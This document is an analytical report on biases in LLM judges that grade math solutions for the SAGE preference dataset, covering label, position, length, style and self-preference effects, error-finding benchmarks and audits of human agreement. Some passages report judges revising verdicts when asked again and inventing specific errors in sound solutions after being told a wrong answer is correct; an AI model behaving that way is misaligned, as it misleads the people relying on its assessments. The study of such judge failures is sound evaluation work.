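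With the labels one way round, all of the movement in the verdicts went towards the summary that the label favoured, but almost none did when the labels were reversed. If the judges were following the labels, their verdicts should have moved towards the favoured summary in both cases. Perhaps the presence of any label pushed them towards the same side both times. The measure gives only the share of the movement that followed the label, so a very small shift can still count as 100%.

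In another test, the judges first gave a verdict with the reversed labels and then saw the original ones. They changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. They may have changed some of them because they were asked again, since models often revise an answer when a user returns to it.

Larger models react to labels too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" between two pieces of creative writing shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 22. SAGE's label probably has a larger effect because it marks a solution as wrong, which is more relevant to a grade than who wrote it.

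#### A correct solution as the standard

A correct solution in the prompt can also mislead a judge if the judge uses it as the standard for every step. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared tasks with one right answer and tasks with many acceptable ones. On tasks with one right answer, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 without it. Part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, which can be acceptable in many forms, the judge scored 0.552 with a reference and 0.565 without one, and the reference led it to object to correct sentences.

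SAGE's task has features of both. The final answer is fixed, but there are many valid ways to reach it. A judge that uses the chosen solution as its standard might mark down the earlier solution that reaches 68 just for using a different method.

Other studies found that references make judges strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), of 624 answers judged against references, 66 were graded too harshly and 5 too leniently. Most of the overly harsh grades occurred where the references were incomplete. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested physics marking and found that anchoring to the supplied reference was the clearest fault.

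Giving a judge the correct analysis doesn't always make it strict, at least when the prompt doesn't also call the answer wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the correct analysis when it graded answers to a Polish legal exam. It gave 90 points to the best answer and 85 to a much worse one, and its scores were higher than the human examiners', especially for the flow of logic.

#### Telling the judge to ignore the answer

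SAGE's prompt already instructs the judge to rate the reasoning even though the conclusion is wrong. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that such an instruction works. They had two models make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. The table shows how far each model's answers were, on average, from those it gave without that information, measured in log-odds of "yes" against "no".

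| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted version added later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but they moved individual answers further from the answers the model gave without the information. Even a redacted version didn't help while the original remained in the conversation. A separate call that leaves out the information solves the problem, because the model never sees it.

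For SAGE, the separate call for the quality score would contain only the problem and the rejected solution. This wouldn't blind the judge completely, because a capable model can solve the problem and see that the answer is wrong. The judge also wouldn't have the chosen solution to help it find the error. A developer could still include the chosen solution in the call that produces the clarity label.

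### A test with the labels shown, hidden and swapped

None of these experiments tested how a judge rates the coherence of a mathematical solution's reasoning after being told that the solution is wrong. They suggest a direction for the bias in SAGE's labels but not its size. A developer could measure the size by grading the same pairs under four conditions.

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
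| Shown | Both solutions, with the correct one identified |
| Shown again | The same prompt, to measure ordinary variation between runs |
| Hidden | Both solutions under neutral names, in random order |
| Swapped | Both solutions, with the wrong one identified as correct |

The prompt should ask for a coherence score for both solutions every time. Otherwise the swapped condition would produce a score only for the correct solution, leaving nothing to compare. At the price Wu and colleagues paid, running all four conditions on the whole dataset would cost about $12.

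A lower score when the label is shown doesn't prove bias, because the label may have helped the judge find a real error. The developer should look at the pairs in which the judge identified the first wrong step without the label. If the scores for those solutions still fall when the label is shown, the judge is probably marking down the reasoning because of its outcome.

The hidden condition offers another way to measure clarity. The developer can have the judge identify which solution is wrong over several runs and count how often it is correct. If it is correct every time, the error is easy for that judge to detect. This count replaces the judge's estimate of what a reader would notice.

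The swapped condition is the hardest to interpret. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges graded much less reliably because they fell back on their own knowledge. A judge that can solve the problem may also reject a swapped label. Its scores would then be weak evidence of how it treats a label it believes, so the prompt should let the judge dispute the label.

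### Order of presentation

A judge has position bias if it favours a response because of its place in the prompt. If SAGE's judge favours the place where the chosen solution appears, the gap between the two solutions looks wider and the clarity grade moves towards High. If it favours the other place, the rejected solution looks better and the clarity grade falls.

Swapping the order of the answers seems to change scores less than it changes the pairwise verdicts that Feng and colleagues tested. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended reasoning about images, found average score differences between orderings of 0.09 with ordinary scoring and 0.16 when the judge scored each reasoning step. No position had a consistent advantage, so order mostly added noise.

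SAGE's prompt has fixed slots for the chosen and rejected solutions, so any position bias favors the same side in every pair. This makes the bias hard to see in the finished labels, since it could have raised the clarity grades across the whole dataset without leaving an odd pattern.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used it to check preference labels assigned according to how the responses were produced. In one type of pair, the chosen response was assembled from answers to smaller subtasks, and the rejected one was the same model's direct answer. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two in both orders. With ties excluded, the chosen response won only 21.1% of the comparisons in the first round of training, but roughly 70% to 80% in later rounds.

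The check showed that most of the early labels were probably wrong. A judge that had been given those labels might have produced reasons to support them.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. SAGE's rubric allows it because the quality score rewards depth, and a long solution can look deep. A long rejected solution would then get a higher quality score and a lower clarity score, while a short one paired with a long chosen solution would get lower quality and higher clarity. But a judge may treat extreme length as a sign of confusion, so the bias could reverse for the longest solutions.

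*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) measured the preferences of four open judges and of human researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. A regression estimated each feature's effect while holding the others constant. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other response on that feature grows by one standard deviation.

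| Judge | Longer response | More citations | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | −1.2 | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | −2.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +1.4 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | −0.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.0 | −12.8 | +9.2 |

The human and Skywork figures for length are too close to zero to count as preferences, and so are the Gemma and Qwen figures for citations. Of the four judges, only Skywork was trained specifically for judging. It has no detectable length bias, but it penalises extra citations far more than people do.

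Hou and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy can hide such differences, though they don't report the accuracy of the four judges. Suppose two judges are both 80% accurate, each disagreeing with people on 20 of 100 pairs. One could make all its errors by choosing long answers and the other by rejecting answers with many citations. Models trained on their labels would then pick up different habits. A developer should therefore check how a judge's errors relate to features such as length, as well as how many errors it makes.

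A preference for length can match human judgment. On a second dataset of 169 pairs, human experts preferred longer answers more strongly than any of the four judges did, with an effect of 21.4 points. The judge should be compared with people on the same kind of text, and neither dataset contains mathematical solutions.

Telling a judge to disregard length has little effect. When Hou and colleagues added that instruction, 97% to 99% of decisions stayed the same. Scoring step by step may help somewhat. In *MM-OPERA*, the correlation between score and length was 0.376 with ordinary scoring and 0.291 with step-by-step scoring. Some correlation is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more good reasoning.

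Developers can also limit the difference in length between paired responses. For the Japanese models described in *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) discarded any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. They also told the judge not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning. They don't report the filter's effect. It stops the model from learning to write longer or shorter answers from the pairs that differ most in length, but it can't correct a biased grade for a pair that stays in the dataset.

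In SAGE, the same filter could remove many useful pairs, since a wrong solution may be long because its author got lost. A less drastic check is to group the pairs by length ratio and compare the clarity labels and scores across groups. If the scores rise with length, a person can read a few long, high-scoring solutions to see whether they deserve their scores.

### Style and formatting

Judges may also reward features that make a response look careful. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists several, including a polite tone, references to authorities, and step-by-step reasoning. In a mathematical solution, the equivalents might be numbered steps, neat equations and a confident conclusion. These features would raise a wrong solution's score and make its error seem less obvious, while messy notation would lower the score of a wrong solution with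 sound ideas and make its error seem more obvious.

Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. With a plain prompt, verdicts shifted 4 to 11 percentage points towards the assertive version. The shift grew to 8 to 14 points when they instructed the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A list of criteria apparently can give a judge more ways to justify a preference for style. SAGE's "coherence and depth" could have the same effect, since a judge can mistake a confident tone for coherence.

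Hou and colleagues found a subtler reaction to surface features. They altered the reference lists of some answers and didn't give the judges access to the sources. All four judges became less likely to prefer an answer when its references had random wrong years. They reacted less to future years, even though these are plainly impossible and so easier to spot than wrong past years. The judges were responding to something in the references, but probably not to their validity.

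### Preference for related models' text

A judge has self-preference bias if it favours its own text or text that resembles it. One possible cause is that a model can predict familiar phrasing more easily and rates it as better writing. A judge may also favour text from models that share its training data, because their phrasing can be similar.

SAGE's judge, DeepSeek's V3, shares a base model with R1, which wrote the chosen solutions. This would make the chosen solutions look better to the judge and push clarity towards High. But the two models that wrote the rejected solutions were also trained on R1's output, so they may share some of its style. The bias could therefore make both solutions look better, and its net effect on clarity may be small.

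Graders can also be less accurate on text from models in general. *BenGER* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on German legal problems. Their scores for the correctness of the result correlated at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by models. The judge's average score was almost identical to the reviewers', so comparing averages alone would not have revealed the problem. A judge tested on human solutions may therefore do worse on a dataset like SAGE's, where models wrote everything, though this result isn't evidence of self-preference.

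The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the models that wrote the responses. SP2DPO averages the grades of three judges from different companies, which should dilute any one judge's bias toward related models.

### When a much smaller model wrote the rejected responses

In many datasets, one model wrote the chosen responses and a much smaller one wrote the rejected responses. The judge may then grade each model's writing style instead of its reasoning. Habits such as repetition or unfinished equations would lower the coherence score and make errors look obvious, even where the idea was good.

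Hiding the labels doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues' judge didn't see the labels, but s1-3B wrote every rejected trace, and the judge could still see that model's style.

In SAGE, DeepScaleR wrote 60% of the rejected solutions. If authorship didn't affect the grades, it would also have written about 60% of the rejected solutions in the easy pool, or about 1,600. A much higher number would mean either that its errors are easier to see or that the judge is biased against its style. Anyone with the labelled data could quickly count them.

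Further tests could tell the two explanations apart:

- Grade some of DeepScaleR's correct solutions for coherence. If they score as low as its wrong ones, the judge is probably responding to style.
- Insert one error into a solution by DeepSeek-R1. The style stays the same, and the developer knows exactly where the reasoning fails.
- Have a third model rewrite both solutions in the same plain style before the judge sees them. A person must check a sample, because the rewriting model may quietly fix the error.

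The second test is the most useful for checking clarity because the developer can choose errors that range from obvious to well hidden. But artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

### Changing how the judge works

Some countermeasures reduce several biases at once. Tapwal and colleagues had their judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the text, and score the summaries from those notes alone. With this method, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after seeing the original labels, compared with 76% to 85% with the plain prompt. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted towards it by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 with the plain prompt.

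Part of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, judges using the notes called 82% to 94% of the near-identical summaries equal, while judges using the plain prompt almost never did. If a judge usually declares a tie, a label or extra text has fewer preferences to change. SAGE's scores don't allow ties in this sense, so the improvement could be smaller there. The improvement is still another reason to put the analysis, with quoted steps, before both labels.

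Another option is to have the judge classify errors instead of assigning scores. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a DeepSeek model judged answers picked by different selection rules. When it used a five-point scale, its systematic errors worked against the difference found by people in 29 of 48 comparisons. When it only named the type of error and a fixed table supplied the score, this happened in 4. SAGE's judge could choose among "no workable plan", "missing step" and "slip in arithmetic", and a program could assign the number.

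Reasoning before the verdict also helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. On difficult chat questions, thinking made the verdicts 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent when the researchers added cues such as extra length or a different order.

Finally, developers can train a judge to resist bias. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models on judgments of the same content with changes in order, length, formatting and other features that shouldn't matter. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, compared with 75.7% without the debiasing stage and 64.8% for DeepSeek-V3. On the other two test sets, the debiasing stage added 1.2 and 3.4 percentage points.

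These gains are modest and may not all come from less bias. The preferred judgments in that stage came from a stronger judge, so the model may have improved partly by imitating it. Measuring how often a verdict changes with the order or length of the responses would test bias more directly, but Yang and colleagues report agreement with reference labels instead.

### What the "Chosen" and "Rejected" slots rule out

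When a prompt has fixed "Chosen" and "Rejected" slots, a developer can't hide the outcome from the judge, because the slot names reveal which solution is correct. The usual check of swapping the two solutions to see whether the verdict changes doesn't work either, because the judge doesn't pick a winner. The developer can still test for order effects by printing the "Rejected" section above the "Chosen" one and seeing whether the grades change, but this doesn't remove the effect of the labels.

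The other measures leave the slots unchanged. A developer can limit length differences, ask for quoted evidence before the grade, turn on a thinking mode, use error types instead of scores, or switch to an unrelated judge.

SAGE doesn't need the slots, however, because a program has already checked the final answers. The prompt could label the solutions A and B in random order, and the program could match each grade to its solution afterwards.

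## Whether judges can assess reasoning that is coherent but wrong

Even a judge with none of these biases has to follow the mathematics, which is hardest when a wrong solution is plausible. The judge has to find the error, work out how much of the rest is still valid, and avoid mistaking fluent writing for sound reasoning. A garbled solution is much easier to grade because its faults are obvious.

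### Coherence, validity and depth

A judge of a wrong solution has to keep three properties apart:

- Local coherence: each step follows from the steps before it.
- Validity: the whole argument proves its conclusion from the facts in the problem.
- Depth: the solution does the difficult work that the problem requires.

A solution with a wrong answer is invalid, but it can still be coherent and deep. SAGE's quality score covers coherence and depth, so its judge has to give credit to an invalid argument that has these qualities.

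*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example from a small model, Qwen2-7B. The problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°.

| Step | What the solution does | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that cosine repeats every 360° | Correct |
| 2 | Subtracts 360° to get cos 568° = cos 208° | Correct |
| 3 | States that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | False |
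| 4 | Uses the rule cos(−θ) = cos θ to get cos 28° | Follows from step 3 |
| 5 | Concludes that n = 28 | Follows from step 4 |

The rule in step 3 lacks a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°). The solution justifies its false rule by saying that cosine is symmetric about 180°, which is true but implies cos θ = cos(360° − θ) instead. A judge with only partial knowledge of these rules could easily accept the step, and would then find no errors in the rest.

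One judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, found the error by testing the rule with θ = 30°, which showed that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same problem in proofs, where one wrong assertion can make the whole argument unsound even if every other step is locally valid.

Researchers disagree about how to label the steps after an error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues label only the first error, because later steps can make sense and still be on a wrong path. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for science and logic, does the same. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) counts a later step as correct if it only restates the current reasoning, but as wrong if it uses the earlier error to reach a conclusion.

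SAGE's rubric doesn't specify which of these rules to use. Two judges could both find the false step in the cosine solution, yet one could give it a 4 because everything else follows and the other a 2 because everything after that step is unsound. The first judge's approach makes more sense for a score that measures plausibility, and the rubric should specify it.

### Early tests of error finding

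ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. The judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. At least three experts checked each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed, so the remaining ones are probably easier to judge than the full set.

The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions ($a$) and on sound ones ($b$), or $2ab/(a+b)$. A judge that calls every solution correct gets 0. The table shows how scores changed with problem difficulty.

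| Judge | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Llama's score almost halved between the easiest and hardest sets, while the score of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, fell by only 11 points.

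The experts also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers for the school problems, and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH. A chosen response that passes an answer check can therefore also contain a false step. Such errors are probably less common in SAGE, because DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than the models in ProcessBench, but they could mislead a judge that uses the chosen solution as its standard.

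*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested longer traces, similar to those in SAGE. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces averaging about 4,400 tokens, and the judge has to find every section that contains an error. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged sections that did contain errors.

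DeepSeek-V3, the model named as SAGE's judge, scored 27.3. On average, it found 32% of the faulty sections, and only 28% of the sections it flagged were faulty. It scored higher on calculation errors (36) than on strategy errors (23). Judges did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on shorter ones.

These results probably understate what SAGE's judge could do, because they date from February 2025 and the judges weren't given a correct solution. They still suggest that its grades are least reliable for long solutions whose main fault is the plan. Length is also a poor sign of depth, since people judged 27% of the sections in these traces redundant.

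### Harder problems and newer judges

Pandit and colleagues applied the test to proofs by much stronger models. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps in these solutions.

GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.4, using the same measure as ProcessBench. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, although it averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench. The weak judges failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, a solution by Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

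Judges' ability to catch errors also depended on which model wrote the solution. All three models that wrote the proofs caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them at this task, more easily than errors by the other two. In SAGE, the small DeepScaleR model's mistakes may likewise be easier to catch than those of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Stronger judges no longer accept almost everything, but they still miss errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at very high reasoning effort, accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. For both models, almost 90% of the invalid proofs they accepted had reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, or structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. A judge can thus be both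 too harsh on valid proofs and too lenient on invalid ones, and moving its threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Newer benchmarks extend these tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses solutions to the 2025 US olympiad in which people planted subtle errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. The errors in the research proofs were not planted, but there are so few that catching or missing a few of them can change a judge's score considerably.

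### Knowing that a solution is wrong and finding out why

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models made the errors themselves; none were inserted for the test. The table shows results for five of the judges when they did not have the correct answer.

| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
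|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3, low thinking | 39% | 90% | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% | 0.595 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.525 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged the most flawed solutions, but only because it flagged almost everything.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges the correct answer. Average balanced accuracy across all eight judges rose from 0.637 to 0.796, mostly because they could now detect wrong answers. On 24 solutions with a correct answer but a flawed step, the judges showed no sign of improvement. A simple rule that compares only the final answers would have scored 0.888.

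The judges were much worse at locating errors. They correctly identified the first error in 26% of the flawed solutions without the answer and in 38% with it. Knowing the answer helped them miss fewer errors (17%, down from 38%), but they more often blamed a step after the real error (35%, up from 21%). When judges with the answer named a faulty step in a flawed solution, they chose the correct one less than half the time.

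Some of these failures reflect real ambiguity, since the physicists and a separate panel of models often chose different steps as the first error. On 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, the judges located 63% of the errors when they had the answer.

SAGE's judge already knows that the rejected solution is wrong, so it can't make the weak judges' usual mistake of passing it, but it can still blame the wrong step. If it calls a harmless line an obvious blunder, it may give the pair a High clarity label when the real error is subtle. SAGE's prompt includes a correct solution that shows the working as well as the answer, which should help the judge avoid this, although Yeadon and colleagues didn't test full solutions.

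A judge may also report an error that isn't there. In another test, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges sound solutions but told them that a wrong answer was the correct one. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new cases, the judge blamed a step within the reasoning and not just the conclusion. A specific criticism is therefore weak evidence that a solution contains an error, unless someone checks the step.

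### Deciding how much an error matters

A judge has to weigh an error correctly as well as find it. *RealMath-Eval* describes cases in which the judge named a student's key error but still gave a higher score than the experts did. The judges tended to be lenient when a solution followed a plausible path or reached a correct result, while the experts withheld marks for missing milestones.

Scoring error also varied between models. On 224 model-written solutions, the mean squared error was 1.24 for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.55 for GPT-5.2 and 7.12 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose typical error was therefore about 2.7 points. This is a reason to calibrate a newer DeepSeek model before using it for SAGE's quality score, though SAGE's scores measure plausibility rather than the marks a solution deserves.

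Splitting the task among several judges may help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports poor agreement with people when a single judge assessed the final answer and all types of reasoning error together. With one judge for the answer and four for different kinds of error, the score for agreement with human labels reached 0.93 out of 1. The test used only 80 examples, and the team used the same examples to develop the specialised judges, so agreement may be lower on new problems.

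#### Missing steps

Judges are particularly poor at detecting omissions in a solution. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to school problems and had four small open models judge whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions.

The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. Failing to flag a deleted step isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reader can often infer the step, and the prompt didn't require a complete solution. But depth depends partly on whether a solution works through the necessary steps, so a judge that fills in missing ones may score a shallow solution too highly.

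Madiraju also tested how a small Gemma model continued a faulty calculation. The model still reached the correct answer 98% of the time when a late intermediate value was missing, but only 35% of the time when that value was wrong. Overall, it flagged wrong values in 34% of cases. A wrong value is easy to accept because the next step can use it, just as step 4 of the cosine solution could use the result of step 3. The model was solving problems rather than judging solutions, but a judge that follows a solution line by line could be misled in the same way.

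### Reasons behind correct verdicts

A judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by pairing a correct answer with one containing a planted error. The errors were invented facts, reversed logic, exaggerated claims and omitted conditions. When a judge picked the correct answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed whether the judge's explanation identified the planted error.

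The explanation did so in 622 of 700 cases, or 89%. On a harder subset, the share ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples in this subset were tiny, so the ranking of the judges means little. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was 11% to 78%.

These figures are probably slightly too low. A person reviewed 120 of the assessments and disagreed with ten, and in all ten Sonnet 4.6 had rejected an explanation that the person accepted. However, the person could see Sonnet's verdicts, which makes agreement more likely.

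Sound explanations are also less useful if the judge is often wrong. On the hard subset, 75% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts had a sound explanation. But it chose the correct answer so rarely that only about 20% of all its judgments had both a correct verdict and a sound explanation, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The judges also did poorly on omissions in a separate set of difficult pairs. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 76%, but chose correctly in only 37% of the 30 pairs with an omitted condition. The seven judges' accuracy on these 30 pairs ranged from 33% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice an omission.

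The 89% figure is encouraging for SAGE's written reasons, but most of the planted errors were easy for these judges to detect, and relatively few of the pairs involved mathematics. The judges were also explaining verdicts they had reached themselves, whereas SAGE's judge is told the verdict.

### Whether a judge has to be able to solve the problem

Being good at solving problems seems to help a judge. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, the judges' ranking roughly followed their mathematical ability. The experts who labelled ProcessBench also became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions.

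Pandit and colleagues nevertheless argue that checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model wrote correctly with the share that it later judged accurately, and the second was usually higher. This comparison favours judging, because a model that writes 60% of its steps correctly and then approves every step also judges 60% of them accurately, without finding a single error. Judging therefore looks easier whenever the model does any better than approving every step.

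*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) is further evidence that models can judge answers to problems they can't solve. On medical reasoning tasks, judging accuracy often exceeded 70% where solving accuracy was below 50%. Judging accuracy was only 20% to 60% on tasks that required combining several conditions. The study counted a judgment as correct if it correctly said whether the final label was right, so a judge could succeed without finding the faulty step.

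Solving a problem isn't enough to make a model a good judge either. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rank its own correct solutions by quality, using school problems it had solved in every attempt. Its rankings correlated at −0.2 with those of a much larger model, so the two slightly disagreed. The larger model's rankings aren't a perfect standard, but the result suggests that a judge can know the answer and still be unable to tell good reasoning from bad.

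#### Reasoning before the verdict

More reasoning usually makes judges better at finding errors. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, majority voting over many short attempts hardly helped. A judge apparently needs to follow an argument carefully, because several quick readings can all miss the same error.

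*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares reasoning with other ways to improve a judge. The table shows how often Qwen3 4B picked the better response on reasoning tasks, and how much computation each method needed.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation relative to the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| With a rubric | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| With seven worked examples | 79.2% | 8.7 |
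| With a reference answer | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| With thinking mode | 96.1% | 2.5 |

The models had at most 4 billion parameters and only had to choose a winner, so the results don't show that thinking helps a judge grade the coherence of a wrong solution. Still, they make SAGE's practice of assigning clarity before the explanation look unwise.

#### The instruction not to solve the problem

Some prompts forbid the judge to solve the problem. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prints one that tells the judge to identify an incorrect step but adds "Do NOT solve the problem". The ProcessBench prompt, printed beside it, has the judge critique the solution paragraph by paragraph, without this ban. Lee and colleagues' step-coherence rubric has a similar ban.

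The ban saves computation and may stop the judge from marking down a valid method just because it would have used another.

But a judge often has to redo part of the mathematics to check a difficult step. In the cosine example, QwQ tested the rule with a number before rejecting it. A judge that interpreted the ban strictly might skip this test and judge the rule by how plausible it sounds. None of these studies compared the same prompt with and without the ban, so the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence on reasoning and mathematical ability still favours telling the judge instead to check every step, work out whatever is necessary, and not penalise a valid alternative method. SAGE's prompt already contains a correct solution, so the judge has less need to solve the whole problem, but it still needs to recalculate doubtful steps.

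### Why errors should gather in the rarest group

A judge probably makes the most mistakes on Low-clarity pairs with high-quality rejected solutions. The errors in these solutions are well hidden and hard for judges to locate, and the coherent reasoning around them can make judges lenient. SAGE has only 59 Low-clarity pairs, so mistakes or changes between runs can determine much of the group's membership. Mistakes can also leave most of the hidden errors outside the group.

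Suppose 100 of the 4,134 rejected solutions contain hidden errors. The judge labels 40 of these Low, along with 1% of the others, which is about 40 more.

| | Labelled Low | Labelled High or Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Error is well hidden | 40 | 60 |
| Error is easier to find | 40 | 3,994 |

In this invented example, the judge correctly separates Low from the other labels in 97.6% of pairs. But half of the solutions it labels Low don't belong there, and it misses 60% of the solutions that should be labeled Low. The same thing can happen whenever a judge looks for a class that is rare and hard to identify.

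The benchmarks show that judges miss more errors on harder problems and often identify the wrong step as the error. We can only infer that these mistakes are concentrated in SAGE's Low group, because none of these studies checked SAGE's labels.

When the judge misses a subtle flaw in a rejected response, the pair can also look mislabelled, because the judge finds nothing wrong with the response in either case. A developer who deletes every such pair would lose some of the most valuable examples.

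In mathematics, comparing the final answers can often show whether the rejected solution is wrong. If the two answers are the same number in different forms, the answer check has failed and the pair should be removed. If their values differ and the chosen answer is correct, the rejected solution must contain an error, even if no judge has found it. A stronger model or a person can then look for the error before the pair gets a clarity label.

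## Agreement with human raters and how to audit the labels

The only known human check of SAGE's labels comes from Wu and colleagues themselves. They reviewed all 59 Low-clarity pairs, 20% of the Medium pairs and 10% of the High pairs, which is about 572 pairs in total. They agreed with the judge on 96% of them and disagreed on about 23.

### What the 96% could mean

Wu and colleagues don't report which labels they disagreed with. This matters because each pair in the Low sample represents only itself, while each pair in the Medium sample represents about five pairs in the dataset and each pair in the High sample about ten. The table shows what would follow if all 23 disagreements had been about the same label.

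| Label in dispute | Share of that label's sample | Disputed pairs in the whole dataset | Agreement across the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 23 | 99.4% |
| Medium | 11% | about 115 | 97.2% |
| High | 8% | about 230 | 94.4% |

In the first case, 39% of the Low labels would be wrong, even though agreement across the dataset would be almost perfect. That is the highest share the result allows. If half the Low labels had been wrong, as in the previous section's invented example, they alone would have produced about 30 disagreements.

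The check is weaker evidence about errors the judge missed. If the reviewers had moved five pairs from High to Low, that would imply about 50 missed pairs in the dataset, nearly as many as the judge found. But those five changes would lower the agreement rate by less than one percentage point.

Chance doesn't explain the 96%. Wu and colleagues don't report kappa, but it would be about 0.93 if the reviewers used the three labels about as often as the judge did. Independent raters seldom agree that closely. Wu and colleagues describe the work as manual verification, but don't say how many people took part or whether they could see the judge's labels. If the reviewers saw each label and decided whether it was acceptable, the 96% is an acceptance rate, which is usually higher than agreement between independent ratings.

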